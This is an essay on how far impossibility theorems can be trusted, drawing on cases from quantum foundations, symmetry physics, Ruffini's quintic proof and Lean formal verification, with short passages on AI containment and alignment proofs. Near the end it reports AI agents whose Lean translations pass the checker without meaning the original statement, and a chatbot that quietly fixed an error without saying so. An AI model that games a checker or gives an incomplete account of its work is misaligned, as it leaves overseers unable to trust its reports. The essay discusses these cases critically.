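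Under two of the premises, physical quantities are represented by operators, the mathematical objects quantum mechanics uses for this purpose, in a way that preserves relations such as sums. A third premise is that a quantity that can't be negative has a nonnegative average. The last is that the average of the sum of two quantities, R + S, is the average of R plus the average of S, even when no experiment can measure R and S together.

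The premise that averages add fails for the groups with identical hidden variables, as the spin of an electron shows. It looks harmless because it holds in everyday cases and for every collection that quantum mechanics describes. For example, if families in a town spend an average of $300 a month on food and $900 on rent, they spend an average of $1,200 on the two combined.

A measurement of spin along any direction gives one of two results, +1 or −1. No experiment can measure the spin along two perpendicular directions, x and y, at the same time. Their sum is still a measurable quantity in quantum mechanics, but measuring it takes a third experiment, with the apparatus turned halfway between x and y, and the result is always √2 or −√2. If hidden variables fix all three results in advance, the results for x and y add up to 2, 0 or −2, which never equals the result for the sum. So no group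 with identical hidden variables can satisfy von Neumann's premise.

A hidden-variable theory doesn't need the values to add up for each electron, only on average. Suppose electrons are prepared so that measuring the sum of their x and y spins always gives √2. Quantum mechanics predicts that measuring spin along x will give +1 for about 85% of them and −1 for the rest, an average of about 0.71. The same is true along y, so the two averages add up to √2, or about 1.41. A hidden-variable theory can reproduce these results if about 85% of the electrons carry the value +1 for x, about 85% carry +1 for y, and all of them carry √2 for the sum. The values then don't add up for any single electron, but no experiment could detect the mismatch because none can measure all three quantities on the same electron.

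### The objection that few people heard

Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, published this objection in 1935. She wrote that von Neumann's proof "stands or falls" with the premise that averages add. The premise follows from the mathematics of quantum mechanics for collections of systems that share a quantum state, but not for smaller groups selected by some undiscovered feature. Assuming that it also holds for these groups means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was supposed to prove.

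Hermann's argument had almost no effect. Del Santo (2026), in *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944–45 debate*, quotes the explanation that she was "young, a woman and an outsider". But according to Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, Hermann had sent an earlier version to several leading physicists in 1933, and Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker took it seriously. Von Weizsäcker conceded in his reply that the mathematics alone could not rule out hidden variables, though he thought that physical considerations did.

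The published version appeared in a philosophical series that few physicists read, and Hermann's summary for a well-known science journal did not mention von Neumann. By then she had come to think that hidden variables were unnecessary. The physicists who knew of her objection probably saw little reason to publicize it, because they agreed with von Neumann's conclusion for other reasons.

Others continued to cite the proof. In a 1943 lecture, the mathematician Edmund Whittaker said that determinism was "definitely disproved" for certain phenomena, and added a simpler argument of his own. A filter set at 60 degrees to the photons' polarization lets a quarter of them through, and one set at 30 degrees lets three quarters through. If each photon carried a hidden label, "pass" or "stop", a quarter would need the label "pass" for the first setting and three quarters for the second. But an experimenter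 can turn the filter while the photons are in flight, so no fixed set of labels gives the right result for both settings.

Erwin Schrödinger, a founder of quantum mechanics, saw that this excludes only hidden variables with two possible values. In a manuscript that Del Santo has now published, Schrödinger gave each photon a number x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let a photon pass a filter at angle φ if x is at least sin²φ. The threshold is 0.75 at 60 degrees, so a quarter of the photons pass, and 0.25 at 30 degrees, so three quarters pass. The photons that pass the 60-degree filter all have numbers between 0.75 and 1, which would make the prediction for a second filter wrong. Schrödinger therefore replaced x with (x − sin²φ)/cos²φ as each photon passes, which spreads the numbers evenly between 0 and 1 again.

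Schrödinger meant the model only to show that nobody had proved such accounts of light impossible. He had long favoured indeterminism and did not propose the model as a true account. He never published it, perhaps because he learned that the physicist Heinrich Pelzer had published a similar one in 1944. In the same debate, the mathematician Henry Piaggio wrote in *Nature* that any such proof shows at best that "the impossibility holds for the problem as formulated".

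### Bohm's theory and Bell's analysis

In 1952 David Bohm published a full hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics. Its particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides their motion. Louis de Broglie had proposed an early version in the 1920s, before von Neumann's book. After Bohm revived the idea, de Broglie admitted that he had overestimated the scope of von Neumann's theorem.

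The theorem does not apply to Bohm's theory because, in that theory, the result of a measurement depends on the apparatus as well as the particle. In Bohm's example, a particle in a box with perfectly reflecting walls can be at rest, yet anyone who measures its momentum will find it moving one way or the other, because the measurement changes the wave and the wave sets the particle in motion. Measuring R, S and R + S takes three different experiments, so the results for R and S need not add up to the result for R + S in each individual case. Bohm wrote that von Neumann had "implicitly restricted himself to an excessively narrow class of hidden parameters".

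The physicist John Bell read Bohm's papers in 1952 and concluded that something must be wrong with von Neumann's proof, but he couldn't study it because von Neumann's book had not yet come out in English. His analysis appeared in 1966 and made the same objection as Hermann's, which he didn't know about. Bell called the adding of averages "a quite peculiar property of quantum mechanical states" and saw no reason to demand it of each hidden state. In a 1988 magazine interview, he called the proof "not merely false but foolish".

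Bell also improved the theorem by requiring averages to add only for quantities that an experiment can measure together. His version still excluded hidden variables for all but the simplest quantum systems. He then found a questionable premise in it, that a measurement's result does not depend on what else the experimenter measures at the same time. Bohm's theory violates this premise too.

### What von Neumann had claimed

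Some philosophers think Bell was unfair to von Neumann. Bub (2010) argues in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* that the premise about adding is a definition. If R and S can't be measured together, nobody can measure R + S by measuring each of them, so von Neumann had to explain what the sum means. On Bub's reading, von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average always equals the sum of the two averages, and a definition can't be false. The theorem then shows that a hidden-variable theory can't represent all its quantities by operators in the way quantum mechanics does. Bohm's theory is consistent with this result.

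Dieks agrees and points out that von Neumann hedged carefully. Von Neumann wrote that it would be "an exaggeration" to say that causality was finished, since quantum mechanics had gaps and might even be false. According to Bohm, von Neumann later considered Bohm's work correct, and even elegant, but expected difficulties in extending it to spin.

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, defend Hermann and Bell. They observe that another of von Neumann's premises already defines the sum of two quantities as the quantity that corresponds to the sum of their operators. The premise that the averages add is therefore a further claim, and it may be false. A hidden-variable theory can drop it for individual hidden states without changing any prediction. Von Neumann wrote that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. Mermin and Schack think he reached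 this conclusion because he blamed the conflict with hidden variables on the premises about operators and overlooked the one about averages.

Mermin and Schack have the better argument about the premise, because a second definition of the sum is available whether or not von Neumann intended it. But the dispute matters little to someone who only wants to know whether hidden variables are possible, because both sides accept that Bohm's theory is consistent and that the theorem doesn't exclude it. Physicists had been repeating a stronger claim than von Neumann proved, and some kept repeating it after Bohm published his counterexample. In 1963, eleven years after Bohm's papers, Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron still described von Neumann's proof as an "early and rather decisive answer" to the question of whether hidden variables are possible.

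People who challenge other theorems now cite the episode as a precedent. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) does so in disputing the usual reading of Gödel's result that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The paper quotes Dieks's summary of the standard story about von Neumann, but Dieks summarized that story in order to dispute it. The precedent shows only that a famous proof can have an unsuitable premise. A challenger still has to name the premise and show what becomes possible without it, as Hermann and Bohm did between them.

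### A theorem about symmetry

In the second case, the physicists who proved the theorem stated most of their premises openly and were frank about the weakest one. In physics, a symmetry is a change that leaves the laws the same. Moving an experiment to another place or rotating it is an external symmetry, because it involves space and time. An internal symmetry changes one kind of particle into another without moving anything. For example, the strong nuclear force stays the same when protons and neutrons are exchanged.

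In the early 1960s many physicists wanted to combine external and internal symmetries into one. Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, a philosophical study of impossibility theorems in physics, explains that this can always be done trivially by listing the two sets of operations side by side. Every external operation then commutes with every internal one, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Physicists wanted a combination in which the order does matter, so that the two kinds of symmetry affect each other.

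One reason was that neutrons are slightly heavier than protons. A particle's mass is tied to the external symmetries, so if exchanging protons and neutrons commutes with all of those, the two particles must have exactly the same mass. In a combined symmetry, the squares of the two masses could differ by a constant, which experiments would determine. Physicists now explain the difference by the quarks that make up the two particles. Another reason was that physicists hoped to put particles with different spins into a single family, which they had managed only in a version that ignored relativity.

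Attempts to include relativity kept failing, and people began to suspect that it couldn't be done. In 1965 Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh proved that a real combination was mathematically possible, but only with features he considered physically unreasonable, such as more than four dimensions in which to move things. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved a stronger theorem, that only the trivial combination is possible if five conditions hold. Two of these are that there are only finitely many types of particle below any given mass, and that particles scatter off each other at almost all energies. Coleman and Mandula called the fifth condition "both technical and ugly" and hoped that someone would remove it.

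Most research on the problem stopped. But Coleman and Mandula had taken for granted a sixth premise, which turned out to be the one that mattered. They assumed that symmetries form a Lie algebra, in which the basic operations A and B are related through the difference AB − BA. In a more general structure, a graded Lie algebra, some operations are related through the sum AB + BA instead. Mathematicians had described such structures in the mid-1950s, more than ten years before the theorem. Graded Lie algebras make possible a new kind of symmetry, now called supersymmetry, which changes a particle into one with a different spin and combines external and internal symmetries in a nontrivial way.

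Three groups discovered supersymmetry independently, and none of them was trying to get around the Coleman-Mandula theorem. Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman, in Moscow, published first, in 1971. They wanted to explain why the weak nuclear force distinguishes left from right. A year later, Dmitri Volkov and Vladimir Akulov in Kharkov were trying to explain the neutrino. In 1974, Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino were extending a string theory idea from two dimensions to four. None of these first papers mentioned the theorem. Wess and Zumino noted the apparent conflict only in a footnote to a later paper.

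The theorem had persuaded people that no theory could have this symmetry, which is a separate question from whether nature has it. The people who found a way around the theorem were pursuing a different goal, so it had not discouraged them. It is hard to say whether someone working on the original problem would have found the same way around.

### Five things to give up

Dardashti proposes a general scheme for theorems like these. Someone has a goal, such as a real combination of the two kinds of symmetry. The theorem derives a contradiction between this goal and several other elements:

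- **Physical assumptions** are claims about the world, such as that there are finitely many types of particle below any given mass.
- **The mathematical structure** represents those claims, as Lie algebras represent symmetries.
- **The framework** is the setting of the proof. Coleman and Mandula worked within a theory of how particles scatter, whereas some earlier theorems were pure algebra.
- **Background assumptions** are further physical claims that the proof doesn't start from but that would be false if someone reached the goal. O'Raifeartaigh's judgement about extra dimensions relied on one.

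A contradiction shows that these elements can't all hold, but not which one to give up. Physicists tend to give up the goal, because nobody has achieved it and the rest looks like established science. But the mathematical structure is often the least established element, because experiments can show that a structure is too limited to describe something but can hardly show that no broader structure would also fit. Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are, at first, best understood as "go theorems", which show researchers where to look for a way to achieve the goal.

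The point about contradictions is correct, but anyone can say of any theorem of this kind that future mathematics might evade it, so the point doesn't help us decide how much to believe a particular one. The words "at first" are important because Dardashti accepts that the case for giving up the goal becomes stronger if replacing an element leads to another contradiction or to something physically unacceptable.

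Sometimes the premise fails only in a particular application. Arrow's theorem shows that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of democratic requirements. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch 2023) compares the theorem's premises to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem rules out one combination of premises, but people can change them. The paper's example is the US Forest Service, which had to choose between plans for an oil and gas lease in a national forest while taking account of local industries, government bodies and the oil company.

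Arrow assumed that voters may rank the options in any order. The plans for the forest had a natural order, say from least drilling to most. If everyone has a favourite and likes other plans less the further they are from it, the group can line up the favourites in that order and choose the middle one. Against any plan with more drilling, it wins the votes of everyone whose favourite is the middle plan or one with less drilling, and they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to plans with less drilling. This requires an odd number of voters, and Freeborn and colleagues note that the Forest Service could count itself twice if the number is even.

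### A theorem that held

Bell's most famous result shows that an impossibility theorem in physics can survive determined attempts to escape it. Bohm's theory has a strange feature, which is that a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle far away. Bell asked whether every hidden-variable theory must be like this. In 1964 he proved that it must if quantum mechanics makes correct predictions. (His analysis of von Neumann came out later, but he had written it first.)

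The simplest version has two experimenters, Alice and Bob, who each receive one particle of a pair. Alice chooses between two measurements, with results a₀ and a₁, and Bob chooses between two others, with results b₀ and b₁. Every result is +1 or −1. The theorem has two premises, locality and freedom of choice. Locality means each result depends only on the experimenter's own choice and on what the particles carry from their common source. Freedom of choice means what the particles carry is independent of what Alice and Bob choose to measure.

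Suppose first that the particles carry definite values for all four results, and consider the quantity

a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they differ, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The quantity is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average over many pairs can't exceed 2. The limit is the same if the particles only carry probabilities for each result, because this amounts to choosing at random between sets of definite values. For certain pairs of particles and suitable measurements, quantum mechanics predicts an average of about 0.71 for each of the first three products and −0.71 for the last, which gives 2√2, or about 2.83.

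Bell's proof also adds averages from experiments that nobody can perform together, but this addition is legitimate. Each average is taken over products of two results that Alice and Bob can obtain on the same pair, and freedom of choice guarantees that all four averages come from the same mixture of pairs. Bell did not need to assume anything about a separate measurement of a sum.

The theorem also makes a testable prediction. Early experiments agreed with quantum mechanics but left loopholes. For example, a signal might have had time to pass between the two sides, or the detectors might have missed so many particles that the ones they detected were unrepresentative. Physicists spent decades closing these loopholes, and several experiments have now each closed all the major ones. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, conclude that local hidden variables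 are excluded "beyond any reasonable doubt", and that any theory that replaces quantum mechanics will have to respect this.

One could still save local hidden variables by denying that the experimenters' choices are free, but only by denying it completely. Del Santo and Gisin report that the conflict persists even if those choices depend almost entirely on what the particles carry, as long as some independence remains.

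### What else people take for granted

Bell's success inspired many further theorems, and some of them repeat von Neumann's mistake. In *Against the 'No-Go' Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics*, Laudisa (2013) examines one that the physicist Anthony Leggett published in 2003. Leggett showed that certain "realistic" theories conflict with quantum mechanics even if they allow influences at a distance. The results of a 2007 experiment agreed with quantum mechanics, and some physicists took this as evidence against realism itself. Laudisa objects that Leggett's theories give particles properties that exist before measurement and don't depend on it. Theorems from the 1960s had already excluded theories of that kind, and Bohm's theory isn't such a theory. If Laudisa is right, the experiment refuted theories that few people had reason to defend.

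People who share this concern can still disagree about a particular premise. Oldofredi (2019), in *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics*, supports Laudisa's general approach but rejects his criticism of a theorem by Nicolas Gisin about deterministic theories with influences at a distance. According to relativity, observers moving at different speeds may disagree about whether Alice or Bob measured first. The first result can't depend on a choice the other person hasn't made yet. Since each is first for some observers, a theory that gives the same results for all observers would make each result independent of the other side's choice, which Bell's theorem excludes. Laudisa considers this argument circular because it assumes from the start that the first result is local. Oldofredi replies that it would be absurd to let that result depend on a later choice. His reply is convincing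 if the order of the measurements has any physical meaning in the theory, as it does in Bohm's.

Whether even Bell's theorem applies depends on what people want to know. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, imagines a salesman with a large black box in an aircraft hangar, who says it is a quantum computer and offers its results as evidence. Correlations that seem to rule out an ordinary machine under Bell's theorem would not prove his claim, because ordinary machinery can produce them if one half of it sends the other a single bit, a yes or no, about its measurement. The two halves have time to do this before anyone compares their results. Physicists rightly ignore this explanation as an account of nature, where it would be an absurd conspiracy, but it is quite plausible that a salesman has put such a machine in the box.

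Cuffaro argues that, in general, a theorem rules out a goal only when combined with judgements about which alternatives are worth considering, and that people rarely state these judgements because everyone in their field shares them. Readers from another field may not share them, and may be asking a different question.

### The scheme applied to containment

Dardashti's scheme also fits the theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues that containment is undecidable. They prove it by showing that a perfect detector of harmful programs could be used to solve the halting problem.

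| Element | In the containment theorem | If we change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A procedure that decides correctly, for every program and input, whether harm will follow | A procedure for one AI, or for a limited class of programs, may exist |
| Physical assumptions | The AI can run any program, and can do harm after any computation | A restricted AI may be possible to check but less useful |
| Mathematical structure | Machines with unlimited memory | With finite memory the question is decidable, but answering it may take far too long |
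| Framework | The theory of what procedures can compute, given unlimited time | A theory of running times or failure rates leads to different theorems |
| Background assumption | Any checker that people could build is equivalent to a computer program | Hardly any computer scientist expects this to be false |

Critics of Coleman and Mandula's theorem had to discover a missing premise, but here the alternatives are already familiar. The most important one concerns the goal. Dardashti warns that ruling out a strong goal does not rule out a weaker one, such as checking a single AI system. Bell's theorem is more powerful in this respect because it covers every theory with local hidden variables, and many opponents of standard quantum mechanics had wanted a local theory.

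Escaping a theorem can also require a sacrifice. Supersymmetry left all five of Coleman and Mandula's stated conditions in place, but Bohm had to accept influences at a distance, and many physicists thought determinism did not justify that. For containment, the sacrifice is whatever capability a restricted AI would lose.

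## How far to trust a proof one has not checked

Most people who hear of an impossibility theorem can't follow its proof, so few get as far as questioning its premises. They have to rely on people who can follow it, as do most experts outside their own speciality. The reception of Paolo Ruffini's theorem about equations shows how badly this can work even when the theorem is true.

### Ruffini and the quintic

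Solving an equation by radicals means finding a formula for its roots that uses only its coefficients, the four operations of arithmetic, and square roots, cube roots and so on. By 1540 Italian mathematicians had formulas for every degree up to 4, but over the next 250 years nobody found one for the quintic, the equation of degree 5. In 1799 Ruffini, a mathematician and physician in Modena, published a book arguing that no such formula exists.

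He asked what happens to a formula when the roots trade places. The coefficients stay the same, because they don't depend on the order of the roots. In x² + bx + c, with roots x₁ and x₂, b is −(x₁ + x₂) and c is x₁x₂. But the square root in the usual formula, √(b² − 4c), equals x₁ − x₂ or its negative, so it changes sign when the roots trade places. Without that change, the formula could not produce two different roots.

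With five roots, no radical can change in the way a formula would need. Suppose a formula builds up a root in stages, each of which takes a pth root, r, of something built earlier, and that nothing built earlier changes when we rotate any three of the roots, moving each into the next one's place, or when we rotate all five. Rotating three roots then leaves rᵖ unchanged, so it can only multiply r by some fixed number f. Three such rotations put every root back where it started, so f³ = 1. We can also produce the same rotation by rotating all five roots twice, in two suitable orders. Each of those rotations multiplies r by a number whose fifth power is 1, so f⁵ = 1 as well. Since f = f⁶/f⁵, f is 1, and r does not change. Rotating five roots amounts to two rotations of three, so that leaves r unchanged too, and the argument repeats at the next stage. The finished formula therefore never changes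 when we rotate three roots, so it cannot equal x₁, which does change when it is one of the three.

This is close to the last version Ruffini published, in 1813. It assumes that we can write every r in terms of the five roots, as we can write √(b² − 4c) as x₁ − x₂, but Ruffini never proved this. Without that assumption, it makes no sense to ask what rotating the roots does to r.

Nobody told him so. According to MacTutor's *Paolo Ruffini*, a biography in an online history of mathematics, he sent his book to Joseph-Louis Lagrange in 1801, sent a second copy when he heard nothing, and wrote again in 1802, still without a reply. A colleague who commented on his second version, in 1803, misunderstood it and raised a mistaken objection. The Institute in Paris appointed Lagrange and two others to examine the proof, and they found little in it worth their attention. The Royal Society in London replied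 that it didn't approve particular pieces of work but was quite sure he had proved what he claimed. Among the leading mathematicians of the time, only Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave a clear verdict, writing to Ruffini in 1821 that the work "proves completely the impossibility" of solving such equations.

Niels Henrik Abel settled the question in 1824 with a proof that included the missing step. A few years earlier, he had believed he could solve the quintic (Rice, 2025, *Abel Answers*). He discovered his mistake after the Danish mathematician Ferdinand Degen asked him for an example. Even Abel's proof had a small error, which Leopold Kronecker corrected in 1879, according to ProofWiki's *Definition:Quintic Equation/Historical Note*.

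Neither Lagrange's neglect of Ruffini's proof nor Cauchy's acceptance of it was a reliable guide, because the theorem was true but the proof was incomplete. The neglect is understandable, since Ruffini's first proof ran to more than 500 pages and he had to invent part of what is now group theory to write it. According to MacTutor's *The development of Galois theory*, Adrien-Marie Legendre dismissed such arguments as "too vague", and given the gap he was not entirely wrong. But a reader who had pointed out the gap would have given Ruffini a chance to fill it.

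### If the argument is sound

In his introduction, Ruffini wrote that he believed he could assert his theorem "if I do not err". Experts often leave that condition out. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put it back in as a formula. They were writing about experts who declare a catastrophe practically impossible, for example that a particle accelerator will destroy the Earth. If X is the event in question and A means that the expert's argument is sound, then

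P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The expert's calculation gives only the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, so the real risk is about a thousand times what the expert reported.

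For a proof of impossibility, P(X given A) is zero and only the second term remains. Take an invented case in which someone announces a proof that no method can align AGI. A listener thinks that if the proof fails, there is a 40% chance that some method exists. What the listener should now believe depends on how likely the proof is to be sound:

| Chance that the proof is sound | Chance that a method exists |
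|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 5% | 38% |

A proof that is 90% likely to be sound changes the listener's mind almost completely, while one that is 5% likely has almost no effect.

P(A) in the table is the listener's estimate, and it should depend on how often people who are certain of such proofs turn out to be right. A speaker who is 100% certain has set P(A) to 1, but if such people are right 19 times in 20, the listener should put P(A) at 95% and the chance that a method exists at 2%. Whether the speaker said 99% or 100% matters only if people who say 100% are right more often. When Landry writes that the impossibility of alignment is "100% possible to know", he is describing his state of mind, and his readers still have to estimate P(A) for themselves.

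*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) quotes a physicist who mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A number like that may be the correct result of a calculation, but nobody is so reliable that only one in 10⁴⁰ of their arguments contains a mistake.

Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. Ord and colleagues looked at a safety analysis for an accelerator at Brookhaven. The analysis took about 30 steps and put the risk of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Two researchers noticed a flaw in the analysis after the accelerator had been running for five years. They corrected it and still found the risk to be extremely small.

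This reasoning casts doubt on every theorem, including Wantzel's, but the doubt can become negligible. If two arguments for the same conclusion each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Generations of students have worked through Wantzel's proof about doubling the cube, and all of them would have had to miss any mistake in it. Repetition by one author helps much less. Ruffini published four versions of his proof, and none included the missing step.

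### How often published proofs are wrong

Nobody has a good estimate of P(A) for mathematics. Ord and colleagues used the retraction rate in biomedical journals, which would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so this is a lower bound on the rate of serious errors in biomedicine. Mathematics may be more reliable than biomedicine.

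The nearest thing to a survey of mathematics is a December 2026 project in which Google DeepMind had its AI model Gemini 4 translate about 28,000 mathematics and computer science papers, most from arXiv, into code for the proof assistant Lean. The model marked 1,109 of them, about 4%, as having a key result it had disproved, according to the Chinese news report *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (新智元, 2026).

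This 4% is not an error rate. DeepMind warns that a mark doesn't mean the paper is wrong, and it had not yet contacted the authors. The model may have mistranslated a result, or taken a statement literally when its author had left out a condition that every specialist would assume. The mark also doesn't cover bad proofs of true results. Some of the 1,109 are probably real mistakes, but no one can say how many until people have gone through them.

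The famous proof of the classification of finite simple groups received a much closer inspection in October 2026. Groups describe symmetry, and every finite group breaks down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. Like an impossibility theorem, it rules out infinitely many things nobody has thought of, in this case every finite simple group not on the list. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages.

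The company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite all this in Lean, which took 24 days and 43.1 million lines. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports many small problems in the published articles, such as typographical errors and missing conditions, and 34 "noteworthy deviations", about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show the list is complete. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the 1986 proof depended on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is still true, and Axiom proved it another way.

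Ruffini's and Wantzel's proofs also had gaps, but their conclusions were true. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) described a less famous case. A correspondent had sent him a counterexample to a lemma in one of his papers, but the main theorem of that part of the paper didn't need the lemma. The correspondent, and apparently the referee, had missed a more basic mistake, an incorrect definition near the beginning.

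Such cases suggest that P(X given not A) is low for established mathematics, meaning that a theorem is usually true even if its proof turns out to be flawed. This is partly because mathematicians test a result against examples and everything else they know, and a false result tends to conflict with one of them. But these cases are a biased sample, because people remember the theorems that somebody repaired. A new theorem that only its author has used has not been tested in this way.

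### How mathematicians come to believe a proof

Mathematicians cannot check everything they rely on either. In 2026 Axiom's software flagged a gap in a 1976 proof by the economist Robert Aumann, who had stated an assumption without proving it. Scott Kominers of Harvard had taught the theorem dozens of times and built on it in his research. Colleagues he called told him that it made sense and that "Aumann knows this", according to *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026). They may well have been right about Aumann, but they were relying on his expertise instead of the written proof.

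In experiments reported in 2009, Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos found that research mathematicians were sometimes more persuaded by an argument when it carried an expert's name than when it was anonymous. They concluded that a name matters only when readers are already unsure of the argument, which is the situation of someone judging a proof they can't fully follow.

Even mathematicians who read the whole argument may disagree. In a 2013 study by Inglis, Keith Weber and colleagues, 109 research mathematicians judged a short proof in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially about whether it was valid, and those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds on learning why others had rejected it. One expert's approval therefore leaves room for doubt, as Cauchy's did. But the dispute was partly about how much detail a proof must give, so the study does not show that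 mathematicians often accept false results.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue and answer each other, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. A track record is the best evidence in principle, because a layperson can often check it, for example by seeing whether an eclipse came on the predicted day. It helps less with impossibility proofs, since hardly anyone publishes enough of them to have one. Goldman also warned that additional experts add little evidence if they merely follow the first. The physicists who kept citing von Neumann's proof against hidden variables are an example.

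It is more useful to find out whether someone able to find a mistake has spent a long time looking for one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. In the first year after a large prize was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 incorrect proofs. In June 1993 Andrew Wiles, who was far more credible, presented a proof over three days of lectures. Several mathematicians began checking it intensively, and after two months one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed another year, and the help of his former student Richard Taylor, to fill it. In July 1993 a layperson would have found that Wiles had excellent credentials and that experts were impressed, but the checking had barely started.

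### What a proof assistant adds

Sometimes even years of checking can't fully establish that a proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that the familiar way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. After several years, a panel of referees were still only 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to have a proof assistant check every step. According to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, this took about 20 years of human work.

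AI has made such work much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its model Claude had written in 11 days. The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's argument, runs to 13 million lines, and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A small program called the kernel checks each step, so nobody has to read the whole proof, which no human referee could do.

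The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this too is "basically an appeal to authority". The same is true of anyone who doesn't run the check. Running it can also be difficult. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, ran out of memory on his own machine and had to borrow one with 96 cores. But a proof assistant has two advantages over Cauchy as an authority. Anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check, and neither fatigue nor an author's reputation affects the result.

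The kernel can also contain mistakes. In 2026, Lean's developers had to fix a soundness bug, the kind that could cause Lean to accept a false proof. Running several independently written checkers, as the Lean community did for the Riemann hypothesis, makes such a bug much less likely to go unnoticed.

The larger risk is that the software has proved something other than what the reader thinks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would immediately find the mistake.

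A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It looks like Goldbach's conjecture, which requires two primes p and q that add up to a given even number n, but it requires p + q − n = 0 instead of p + q = n. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers never goes below 0, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement is true, but it is not Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis is an independent researcher and posted this on Preprints.org, which Aaronson suggested treating as a warning sign, but anyone can check the example with a little arithmetic.

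A specialist can read the statement of a theorem about whole numbers in a minute, but the definitions needed to state the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's proof works. If a definition had left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could succeed. The proof is weaker evidence that the list is not too long, because a longer list makes the theorem easier to prove.

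Readers may also assume that a check covers more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader told only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so. Because of a sign error, OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers that had no code.

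Training an AI to satisfy the checker doesn't remove this problem. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems translate mathematical statements into Lean. When an AI agent could see Lean's error messages, Lean accepted far more of its translations, but nearly half of that gain was translations that failed a separate test of whether they meant the same as the original.

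Finally, the written proof that comes with a checked theorem may still be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x + 1)(x − 1)². When asked to turn this proof into Lean, the chatbot corrected the mistake without saying so and returned a valid proof. Bastounis and colleagues also found less elementary mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five.

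This matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse its intermediate results, but it matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes that it is. They also prove that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the undecidability theorems about AI, that result is about all possible cases, so a specialist can still compare a single statement with its translation.

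### Checked theorems about AI

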